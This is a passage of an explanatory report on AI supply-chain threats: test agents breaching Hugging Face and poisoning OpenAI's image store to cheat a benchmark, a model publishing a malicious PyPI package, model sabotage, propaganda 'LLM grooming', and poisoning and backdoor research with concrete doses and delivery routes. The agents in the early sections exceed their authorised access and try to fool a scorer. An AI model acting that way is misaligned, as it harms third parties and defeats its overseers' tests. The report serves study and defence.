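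Hugging Face first said that the only customer assets the agents accessed were "the set of ExploitGym/CyberGym challenge solutions stored in five datasets" (quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). CyberGym is a test of cyber skills related to ExploitGym. The company later said only that the five datasets' names and files suggested a connection to the two tests. The agents therefore probably took benchmark solutions, but Hugging Face does not claim that every file was a solution.

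Besides the customer content in the five datasets, the agents read an internal database, downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system. Hugging Face reported no sign that the agents had copied the database in bulk.

Other people could also have taken some of this material without breaking into anything, because the agents stored it in public. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes two open Hugging Face repositories where the agents left tools and stolen files over eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July. HiddenLayer retrieved 510 files, including a cloud credential that stayed valid for several hours after the agents posted it and a database password with no expiry date. The published accounts do not describe anyone else using these credentials.

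For the supply chain, it matters more whether the agents could change Hugging Face's software than what they read. They created credentials that let them edit a small number of internal repositories, and on 13 July they altered one and submitted a draft of the change for review. OpenAI says this started the repository's automated build system, which sent a signal to an outside address. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, following Hugging Face's account, says controls blocked the attempt to run code there. Both could be true if the build system started but the controls stopped it from revealing any passwords. Both accounts agree that the change never became part of a product.

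Hugging Face inspected every repository that the passes could reach and compared its published packages and ready-made software images with their expected digital fingerprints. The fingerprints matched, which is strong evidence that the packages and images were not altered, because even a tiny change would produce a different fingerprint. The company also found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. This finding is weaker, because tampering might not have left a trace in the records that staff examined, but there is no specific reason to doubt it.

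OpenAI's reconstruction supports the same conclusion from the attackers' side. It lists many things that the agents read, copied and ran, but no altered public model. Both companies had reasons to play down the damage, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the extent of the break-in, which was outside their investigation. Still, the two companies worked from different records, and a large campaign against public models would probably have appeared in at least one set.

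### An intruder with no reason to poison models

Hugging Face and OpenAI both concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which had no solution to steal. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

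On either reading, the agents' goal did not require them to harm Hugging Face's users. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' written reasoning is direct evidence of their aim, of a kind that investigators of human attackers rarely get. But Wijk and colleagues had so much of it that they relied on AI agents to read most of it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

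HiddenLayer found that the agents' tools included programs for listing everything in a cloud account and searching old backups of hard drives. It also found a change to a software image that it could not explain. In its view, nothing in the files alone distinguished the tools from those of an attacker with much broader aims. Someone who did want to poison models could have used much of the same access.

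Such a person might not have needed to break into Hugging Face's servers. On 10 July one agent found 14 users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and confirmed that their accounts had permission to write to the site. A hostile attacker could have used those credentials to replace any models the owners had published. The harm would depend on who the owners were, which OpenAI does not say. The agents later used stolen signing material to forge a pass and download a private 731 MB file from a user's account. OpenAI does not say whether they could have forged one that let them change a popular model.

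The case shows that an attacker can get deep into a major model repository within days. The agents never tried to distribute a poisoned model, so the case does not prove that an attacker could have done so unnoticed. Replacing weights would also have given Hugging Face and its users something new to detect.

The agents' access was much more impressive than their technique. The flaws they found were unknown to Hugging Face but of familiar kinds, and the agents relied heavily on passwords with excessive permissions. They hid their activity inconsistently. They encrypted and split up stolen data so well that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, according to noze. But they also repeated the same attacks for no reason, guessed at file names they could have looked up, and left some status messages unencrypted.

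RAND's resource scale does not suit this case because it relies on the number of people involved, and no person was directing the agents. The cost is also hard to estimate because OpenAI has not published what the agents' computing time cost. However, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free credits just to analyse the records, which is 40 times the budget RAND gives for an OC2 operation.

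Less is publicly known about an earlier intrusion at Hugging Face. On 31 May 2024 the company announced that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces and suspected that someone had read some of the "secrets" stored there, which are the passwords and keys that a Space needs to use other services. Hugging Face cancelled some of the affected keys, told their owners and reported the breach to the police and data protection authorities. A stolen key with write permission could have let the intruder alter its owner's models, but the company did not mention any such change in its announcement. It also did not name a culprit or say how many secrets were involved.

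### Supply chain attacks by models under test

The July agents did poison one supply chain, OpenAI's. From 9 July, some of them tried to replace a trusted software image in OpenAI's internal store with one they controlled. The image was for a target machine in the cyber test. If a target had started from the false copy, the agents could have run any command on that machine and completed their task. They put the false image in the store under the trusted name, but OpenAI found no sign that any machine had fetched or run it. Wijk and colleagues likewise saw agents prepare easier versions of their targets, but never saw them get the store to supply one.

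This was a full supply chain attack that exploited a previously unreported flaw. The attacker's aim was only to pass a test. An attacker can have reason to use this method without intending wider harm, because it is useful to anyone who wants to run code on a machine they cannot reach directly.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during cyber tests that the company had set up incorrectly, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, which ran on 15 systems outside the company.

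The code ran on fifteen systems, some of which may have been security companies' test machines. That is far fewer than the 119,000 downloads of the March LiteLLM versions, but a download doesn't mean that the code ran. The access involved was slight, and criminals have published malicious packages on the same public index for years. The new development was that a model did so during a test.

A simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gives some evidence of how often models do this. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply chain attack against targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, and every target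 was simulated.

The newer model therefore carried out such attacks more than four times as often under these conditions. The rate reflects ability as well as willingness, because a model that is better at attacks will complete more of those it starts. It is also weak evidence of how Astra behaves for ordinary customers. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI was testing its own product and did not repeat the institute's simulation, but its experiment suggests that rates can differ greatly between test setups.

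The Hugging Face and PyPI incidents count as attacks in practice under the definition used for XZ because they hit real targets, while the institute's simulation does not count. None of these cases shows a criminal or a state using AI agents to attack a model's supply chain, although the ARTEX models on Hugging Face suggest that someone has begun to try.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

An insider already has access that the July agents had to steal. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that in August it had dismissed an intern on its commercial technology team for maliciously interfering with the training of models in a research project. The BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* (2024) reports that the company said the sabotage did not affect its commercial operations or its large language models.

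Rumours on Chinese social media claimed that the intern had disrupted a system of more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost ByteDance tens of millions of dollars. The company called these claims seriously exaggerated. Anonymous posts also claimed that he had hidden harmful code in saved model files and altered colleagues' model weights, and some said he did it because he was angry about how the team shared its computing power. If these posts were true, the case would include real model tampering, but nobody has published evidence that outsiders can check.

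Reuters reported in November 2024, citing a state-owned Chinese newspaper, that ByteDance was suing the former intern in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The company accused him of manipulating code and making unauthorised changes to training tasks. The sum is one side's allegation, not a measurement of the loss, but ByteDance had every reason to claim as much as it could support, and the sum is still far below the tens of millions in the rumours.

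| Claim about the ByteDance case | Standing |
|---|---|
| An intern disrupted model training and lost his place | ByteDance confirmed it |
| He did so by manipulating code | ByteDance alleged it in court |
| Commercial products and large language models were unaffected | ByteDance's word alone |
| The sabotage hit 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars | Rumour, which ByteDance denied |
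| He altered colleagues' weights | Rumour |

Sabotage of the company's own research is confirmed, but no user is known to have received a tampered model. Disrupting training is easier than planting a backdoor, because a backdoored model must still work well enough for the company to release it. But an insider who can secretly change training code has the access needed to plant a backdoor. Training runs often fail or give odd results for innocent reasons, so colleagues may spend weeks looking for a bug before they suspect sabotage.

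## Field evidence of poisoned training data and altered model weights

No victim, developer or independent investigator has publicly confirmed that an attacker planted a backdoor in the weights of a model in use, or that planted training data gave such a model a hidden behaviour. The rumour that ByteDance's intern altered his colleagues' weights is about the closest public evidence of a hostile change inside a company's model. In November 2026, the accounts Mir2k and timdedid changed how their models answered users, but they did it through the chat templates.

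The newest claims about altered weights come from researchers' demonstrations. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a Qwen model that ProjectDiscovery trained to reveal passwords and keys when triggered, and a backdoor that Pillar Security and Fujitsu hid in the built-in memory of some newer models. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* covered a third demonstration, in which a Microsoft researcher edited a handful of a model's neurons. Neither article describes an attack on an unsuspecting user.

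Nobody knows how often data poisoning happens either. The security company Vectra AI says in its guide *Data poisoning* that it found no figure in any analyst report or survey it checked. The guide still calls the threat "no longer theoretical", but its first example is the malware in the fake OpenAI release of May 2026, which was an ordinary Windows infostealer and changed no model, and its second is an experiment.

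### Searching and training

Many writers use "data poisoning" for two different ways a chatbot can come to repeat a planted claim. In the first, the developer trained the model on the text, which slightly changed the weights. Every copy of the model carries that change, and deleting the web page later doesn't undo it. In the second, called retrieval, the chatbot searched the web when the user asked, and its software added the page to the text the model received. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged, and the claim can vanish from the answers as soon as the search engine drops the page.

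Timing often shows whether a chatbot learned a false claim in training or found it by searching the web. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about the best hot-dog eaters among technology reporters. The page ranked the journalist first, citing a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots, including Google's Gemini app, were repeating the ranking. Developers take far longer than a day to train, test and release a model, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching. The incident is therefore poor evidence of training-data poisoning.

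AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes r/poison, a Reddit group with 46,000 followers, whose members discuss how to feed false information to the programs that collect data for AI companies. Its main example of such groups' success is a DuckDuckGo AI search summary that once included the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries draw on current search results, so this claim probably also came from retrieved pages rather than training data.

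Planting text for an AI system to retrieve takes little skill and no access to the AI company. It can mislead people, but the attacker has to keep the page near the top of the search results for the effect to last.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots on a large scale is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month.

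The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, took this mismatch as a sign that the network was writing for machines, a tactic it called "LLM grooming" (LLM means large language model). In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the group's researchers described this only as a "potential intent".

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. For each claim, it gave every chatbot a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt designed to produce misinformation, which sometimes included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers (12.4%) linked to Pravda articles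 containing false claims.

The widely cited 33% figure doesn't measure the network's influence. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot urged caution about the claim, and a third of the prompts were designed to elicit a bad answer. Of the 151 answers that repeated a claim (33.55% of 450), at least 95 did not link to the network. The network copies its articles from Russian state media and other sources, so chatbots could have picked up the same claims elsewhere. In July 2024, NewsGuard had found a similar rate, 32%, for stories from another propagandist, John Mark Dougan, who used fake local news sites. Chatbots of that period may have been bad at handling obscure falsehoods regardless of who published them.

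NewsGuard also blurred the difference between retrieval and training. It begins its report by accusing the network of infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", but later describes the tactic as saturating training data. Meduza (2025) then put "training data" in its headline, although NewsGuard had not tested what any model learned in training.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. On 22 April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, running each prompt four times in each city. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known falsehoods, and five closely matched obscure claims in Pravda articles. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim, and Gemini produced about two-thirds of those.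 Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to a Pravda site, but only four used the link to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the site as one side in a dispute, which still gives it some credibility.

Almost all the links appeared in responses to NewsGuard's prompts and the obscure prompts. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", topics that reliable sources barely cover. If a user asks about a claim that only the Pravda network has written about, a search returns Pravda articles, and the chatbot has little else to use. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of questions.

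This is a good explanation of how the links got into the answers, but weaker evidence against a deliberate campaign. Planted text should have the most influence on topics that little else covers, whether the chatbot finds it by searching or learned it in training. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit these gaps would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps without targeting them.

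Their sample was small, as they acknowledge, and 416 answers to 13 prompts are less informative than answers to 416 different prompts would be. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its full scoring rules. The two teams used different questions, chatbots and scoring, so 33% and 5% can both be accurate, but neither is an estimate of how often ordinary users see Russian propaganda.

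### Follow-up studies

Later studies mostly looked at which sources chatbots cite. ISD, a disinformation research institute, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. The German broadcaster NDR ran 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The largest study is *LLM grooming, measured* (2026). Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, who work with a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election.

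| Study | Subject of the questions | Answers repeating false or contested claims | Russian sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 claims that Pravda spread | 34% | Pravda in 12% of answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, mostly obscure | 5% | Pravda in 8% of answers |
| ISD | The war in Ukraine | Not the main measure | State-attributed sources in almost a fifth of answers |
| GDI | Topics with little mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% | Not the main measure |
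| NDR, in Centrum.cz | 30 queries | Not the main measure | Pravda for 2 of the 30 |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvia's 2026 election | Answers were generally factual | Pravda made up 1% of citations of hostile-state sources |

GDI's figure is much higher than the 5%, but GDI deliberately chose topics where chatbots were likely to fail and counted contested claims as well as false ones. GDI attributes the result to chatbots searching the web and finding little except Kremlin-aligned sites. This supports the data-void explanation and suggests that newer models still have the weakness.

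Data voids do not explain everything, because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that assistants cited hostile-state sources most often on well-documented topics. The language of the question also mattered. The assistants cited such sources in 34.6% of their Russian answers, 9.8% of their English ones and 4.0% of their Latvian ones. Most of these sources were overt Russian state media and institutions, and the share did not rise before the election, as it might have if someone had been running a campaign. The researchers mainly blame how the assistants choose sources. In a comparison during Sweden's election, 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited such sources.

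The American Sunlight Project, which coined the term "LLM grooming", estimates in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. The group started with the number of people who use chatbots for news, then estimated how many ask about Ukraine, how many answers they get and how many of those answers show Russian influence. An error at any step carries through to the total. For example, the group used Google searches as a proxy for what people ask chatbots, and the two may differ a lot. The total is best read as a rough guess at exposure, and it cannot show whether any model learned propaganda in training.

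A different Russian organisation provides better evidence of intent. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarises Bloomberg's analysis of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a company under US, UK and EU sanctions for its part in Kremlin disinformation campaigns. One plan called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, with monthly edits to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms. The agency also proposed an imitation of Wikipedia for Armenia shortly before an election there. Bloomberg found three similar sites, which their hosting company later blocked. These plans were a contractor's proposals to a client, so they are not evidence of results. The word "train" may also be used loosely, since a former US State Department official described the method as a way to reach chatbots indirectly through search engines.

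None of these studies isolated the effect of training. The closest evidence is that all ten chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated false claims, including two that did not cite sources. But those two may have searched the web without citing what they found, or accepted a false assumption in a leading question without having seen the claim before. A better test would switch off web search and compare versions of a model from before and after the network published a particular claim. Some effect from training is plausible, since researchers have changed models in the laboratory with as few as 250 planted documents, but it may be much harder to teach a model a false claim that many other pages contradict.

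### Artists, activists and jailbreakers

Some people try to poison training data openly, as a protest or to protect their work. Nightshade, a tool for artists, alters images in ways that people can hardly see but that should teach a model the wrong artistic style. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian summary of a MakeUseOf article, also describes "tarpits" such as Nepenthes, which trap an AI company's crawler, the program that collects web pages, in an endless maze of linked junk. The internet company Cloudflare offers a commercial version that sends crawlers through AI-written pages. Tarpits mainly waste the crawler's time and computing power, and they change a model only if the junk gets into its training data.

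Rambler's summary concludes that nobody can prove a widespread effect. AI companies rarely comment on poisoning, and they clean the data before training on it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its crawlers encounter poisoning attempts, which doesn't show that any succeeded. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* also gives filtering as a reason that commercial models are hard to poison. Nobody has published a measurement of Nightshade or a tarpit changing a deployed commercial model. An artist's altered images might still affect a small model trained mostly on that artist's work, because they would make up far more of the data.

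Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, aims to damage AI models. It supplies poisoned material, including code with deliberate bugs, for website owners to feed to crawlers. According to Futurism, a source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. That claim rests on the source's word, but if it is true, the members may know which material gets through the companies' filters. It is not publicly known how much of the material companies have collected or whether it has affected any model. Any damage would also be hard to trace to the faulty code, because models already learn from huge amounts of code with accidental mistakes.

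Lakera, which sells AI security products, writes that "real incidents" show poisoning can occur at any stage of a model's life. One commonly cited example is Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Users reported that they could get past its restrictions just by typing the name of Pliny, a well-known writer of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The suggested reason was that xAI had trained the model on posts full of Pliny's prompts. Outsiders could not check this, and Grok may have looked the prompts up instead, since it can search posts on X while it answers. Even if the model did learn them in training, people also post jailbreaks to show off or to help other users, so their presence in the data does not prove that anyone planted them there.

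### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

The strongest field evidence of trigger-like behaviour in a widely used model concerns DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The security company CrowdStrike ran the model from its published weights, so a filter in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks, each with 121 variations in the model's standing instructions. For example, the instructions might say that the code was for a bank or for a company in Taiwan. CrowdStrike sent every prompt five times, or 30,250 prompts per model, and had a language model grade the security of the code.

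R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no added details. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure, though none of these details were relevant to the programming tasks.

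The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Each variation received 250 answers, so by a standard calculation the 27.2% has a margin of error of at least five or six percentage points. Chance usually exaggerates the most extreme of 121 results, and CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for this. A human checked 85 of the grades and found the automated grader 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code. However, these problems would not easily explain why several politically sensitive subjects had similar effects.

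CrowdStrike also asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The result looked finished, with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. The company repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for a football fan club had less serious flaws.

R1 more consistently refused politically sensitive requests to write code for Falun Gong. It did so in 45% of cases, often after planning the whole answer in its reasoning. Since CrowdStrike was using the bare model, the refusals must come from the weights. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may well have trained the model to refuse. Some customers may not want that, but it would be a developer controlling its own product rather than an outsider tampering with it.

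CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow behaviour unexpectedly makes it behave badly in other areas. If R1 learned to associate Falun Gong with something bad, mentioning the group might make the model's behaviour worse in general, including the code it writes. A simpler possibility is that determining whether a subject is allowed leaves less of the model's capacity for writing secure code. CrowdStrike did not have the information to test either explanation.

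VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance into a supply-chain vulnerability", which implies a purpose that CrowdStrike did not find. Uren (2025), in a security newsletter on Lawfare, treated the result as a case of a model following the party line and discussed it alongside Elon Musk's Grok.

The behaviour would also make a poor backdoor. Most of the code that R1 wrote with the sensitive words present was no worse than usual, and an attacker could not predict which program would be vulnerable or how. In one example the code was invalid, so the customer would probably have noticed the problem before using it. A backdoor that reliably inserted the same subtle flaw would be more useful. An attacker might choose an unreliable one because it is easier to deny, but by that reasoning almost any bias could be a suspected attack.

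The case matters to the supply chain whatever the cause, because developers often train one model on another's output and may pass on flaws that nobody knows about. CrowdStrike found much the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers.

### What proof of tampering would require

A convincing case would need access to the weights, a known trigger, a clean version of the model for comparison and evidence of intent. Anyone can examine R1's weights, but outsiders cannot examine those of a closed chatbot, so they cannot tell whether a strange answer comes from the weights, a search result or a hidden instruction.

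The first check on an open model is to compare its file with the one its developer published. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signatures for this because, as Help Net Security quotes them, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". People often change open models to shrink them or adapt them to new tasks, so a mismatch proves only that the file has changed. As with LiteLLM's October release, a matching signature would not reveal tampering that happened before the developer released the file.

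An investigator then has to show that the trigger causes the behaviour. The behaviour should appear when the trigger is present and disappear when it is absent, and similar words should not have the same effect. Finding an unknown trigger is a separate and much harder problem. CrowdStrike could guess where to look because China's political sensitivities are well known, but an attacker could choose any phrase as the trigger.

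The right comparison depends on how the attacker is suspected of changing the model. A doctored copy should be compared with the original. Testing for poisoned data would require retraining the model without the suspect documents. This is extremely expensive for a large model, but a smaller one trained on the same data could give a useful indication. For R1, DeepSeek could test a version from before the political training. If that version wrote equally good code for everyone, the political training would be the likely cause of the difference in quality, though this alone would not show that anyone intended it.

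Evidence of intent usually has to come from outside the model, such as from account records, messages or payments. Sometimes the behaviour itself suggests intent. For example, if a model sends passwords to a particular server when it sees a meaningless phrase, that is hard to explain as an accident. The Social Design Agency's documents are good evidence of intent, but nobody has connected them to a change in any model's weights. In R1's case, researchers have measured a behaviour, but there is no evidence that anyone intended it.

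AI companies could test whether the Pravda network's articles affect what a model learns. They can search their training data for the articles, train one small model with them and one without, and ask both about the network's claims with web search switched off.

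## Experiments that tamper with models, data and repositories

Researchers who plant a backdoor know the trigger, have a clean model for comparison and can count how often the attack works. Investigators of a suspicious model usually have none of these advantages. Experiments can therefore measure how much model tampering costs and how often it succeeds, but inferring what attackers are probably doing from those figures requires further argument.

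### Buying part of a dataset

Many image datasets are too large or too legally awkward to copy, so their publishers distribute a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues noticed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that some of the listed domains had expired. Anyone who bought one could put new pictures at the old addresses, and the next person to download the dataset would receive them.

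At 2023 prices, an attacker spending $60 a year on expired domains could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of captioned images. That is about 40,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. To find out whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served no images.

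The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The model misidentified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. A second attack, which made an image generator's safety filter classify a chosen picture as indecent, worked more than 90% of the time. An attacker could afford to replace far more pictures than these attacks needed.

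The same team found a weakness in datasets built from Wikipedia. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but AI developers train on scheduled snapshots of the site. The snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could make a false edit just before an article's turn, and the edit would stay in that snapshot permanently.

Carlini and colleagues recommended that publishers include a digital fingerprint of each picture so that users can detect replacements. Six of the ten datasets added fingerprints, but three newer datasets that the researchers checked later had none. The prices are several years old and apply to image datasets that users download from a list, not to the private text collections of large AI companies.

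### Why 250 documents may be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested an assumption common in earlier research on poisoned text, that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%. If that were true, larger models would be safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to supply more poison. The researchers worked mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre.

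The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

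Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Souly and colleagues followed a common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

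The table shows how many documents an attacker would need if a constant share were required. The last row gives the result of the same calculation for a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents at a constant 0.1% | Documents at a constant 0.0035% | Documents that sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 830 | 250 |
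| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 2,900 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 5,400 | 250 |
| 500 billion | 10 trillion | 6 million | 208,000 | Nobody has tested this |

At 13 billion parameters, the constant-share assumption overstates the attacker's work by a factor of about 20, even with the smaller share. If the pattern continued to 500 billion parameters, the factor would exceed 800. The pattern may arise because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

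Souly and colleagues also taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They then poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

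The 250-document result may not extend to more harmful behaviours or to leading commercial models. Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and of little use to most attackers, and the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the planted behaviour would survive the training that a company normally gives a model before release. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

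### Teaching an agent to run an attacker's command

In an October 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues tried a behaviour much more useful to an attacker. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. They poisoned only the web text, to try to make the agents respond to a trigger by downloading a script from an attacker's server and running it. The attacker could then change the script at any time without touching the model again.

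One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on Anthropic's machines. An attacker could use the second kind of trigger to target one organisation without any access to it.

After training on text that was 0.1% poisoned, followed by three further rounds of clean training, the largest agent produced the harmful command for 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary-looking path and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. The clean training barely reduced the effect. The agents almost never produced the command without a trigger and did as well as clean agents on normal tasks.

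Hu and colleagues arrived at the 92.7% by running each prompt 32 times and counting it as a success if the command appeared at least once. A success rate of about 8% per run would produce that figure. They argue that an attacker needs only one success and that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times. That argument is reasonable for a common file path, but less so for a trigger that the attacker has to plant again each time.

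This experiment also used much more poison than the 2025 study. Its figures imply that 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 short documents. When the researchers cut this to 2,500 documents, using the rare string and the largest model, the agent produced the command for 1.4% of prompts. Those 2,500 documents contained slightly more text in total than the 250 that had reliably produced gibberish. A complex behaviour therefore seems to need far more poison than a simple one, at least with this trigger. However, the 1.4% figure comes from a single training run, and scores can vary by chance. At the full dose, one run scored 20.0%, although the average of three was 10.5%.

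Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their experiment does not replicate the claim that the required number of poisoned documents stays constant. It does answer two questions that Souly and colleagues had left open, by showing that a harmful action can survive ordinary later training and can be more useful to an attacker than gibberish. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in plain prose also worked much better than ones that imitated a conversation, which makes filtering out conspicuous examples a less promising defence.

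### Getting the text into the training data

Both teams put the poison into the training set themselves. An outsider would have to publish it somewhere and hope that a developer collected it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds of this for one route, posting comments on other people's web pages.

They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced comments with planted text in their own copies of those pages and ran the copies through the programs that a leading open project uses to prepare its data. The planted text survived extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, or about one page in 750.

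At that rate, an attacker would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which is ordinary work for a spammer with an automated program. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300. Inserting the 500,000 documents behind the 92.7% result would take attempts on more than 370 million pages of all kinds, or nearly 13 million with comments, and would be hard to do unnoticed.

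Even the lower figure is optimistic for an attacker. Graf and colleagues' planted comments averaged under 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment were many times longer. Those documents were also mostly gibberish, which a quality filter would be more likely to catch. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in normal sentences. They posted nothing on real websites, so the estimate doesn't account for spam filters and moderators.

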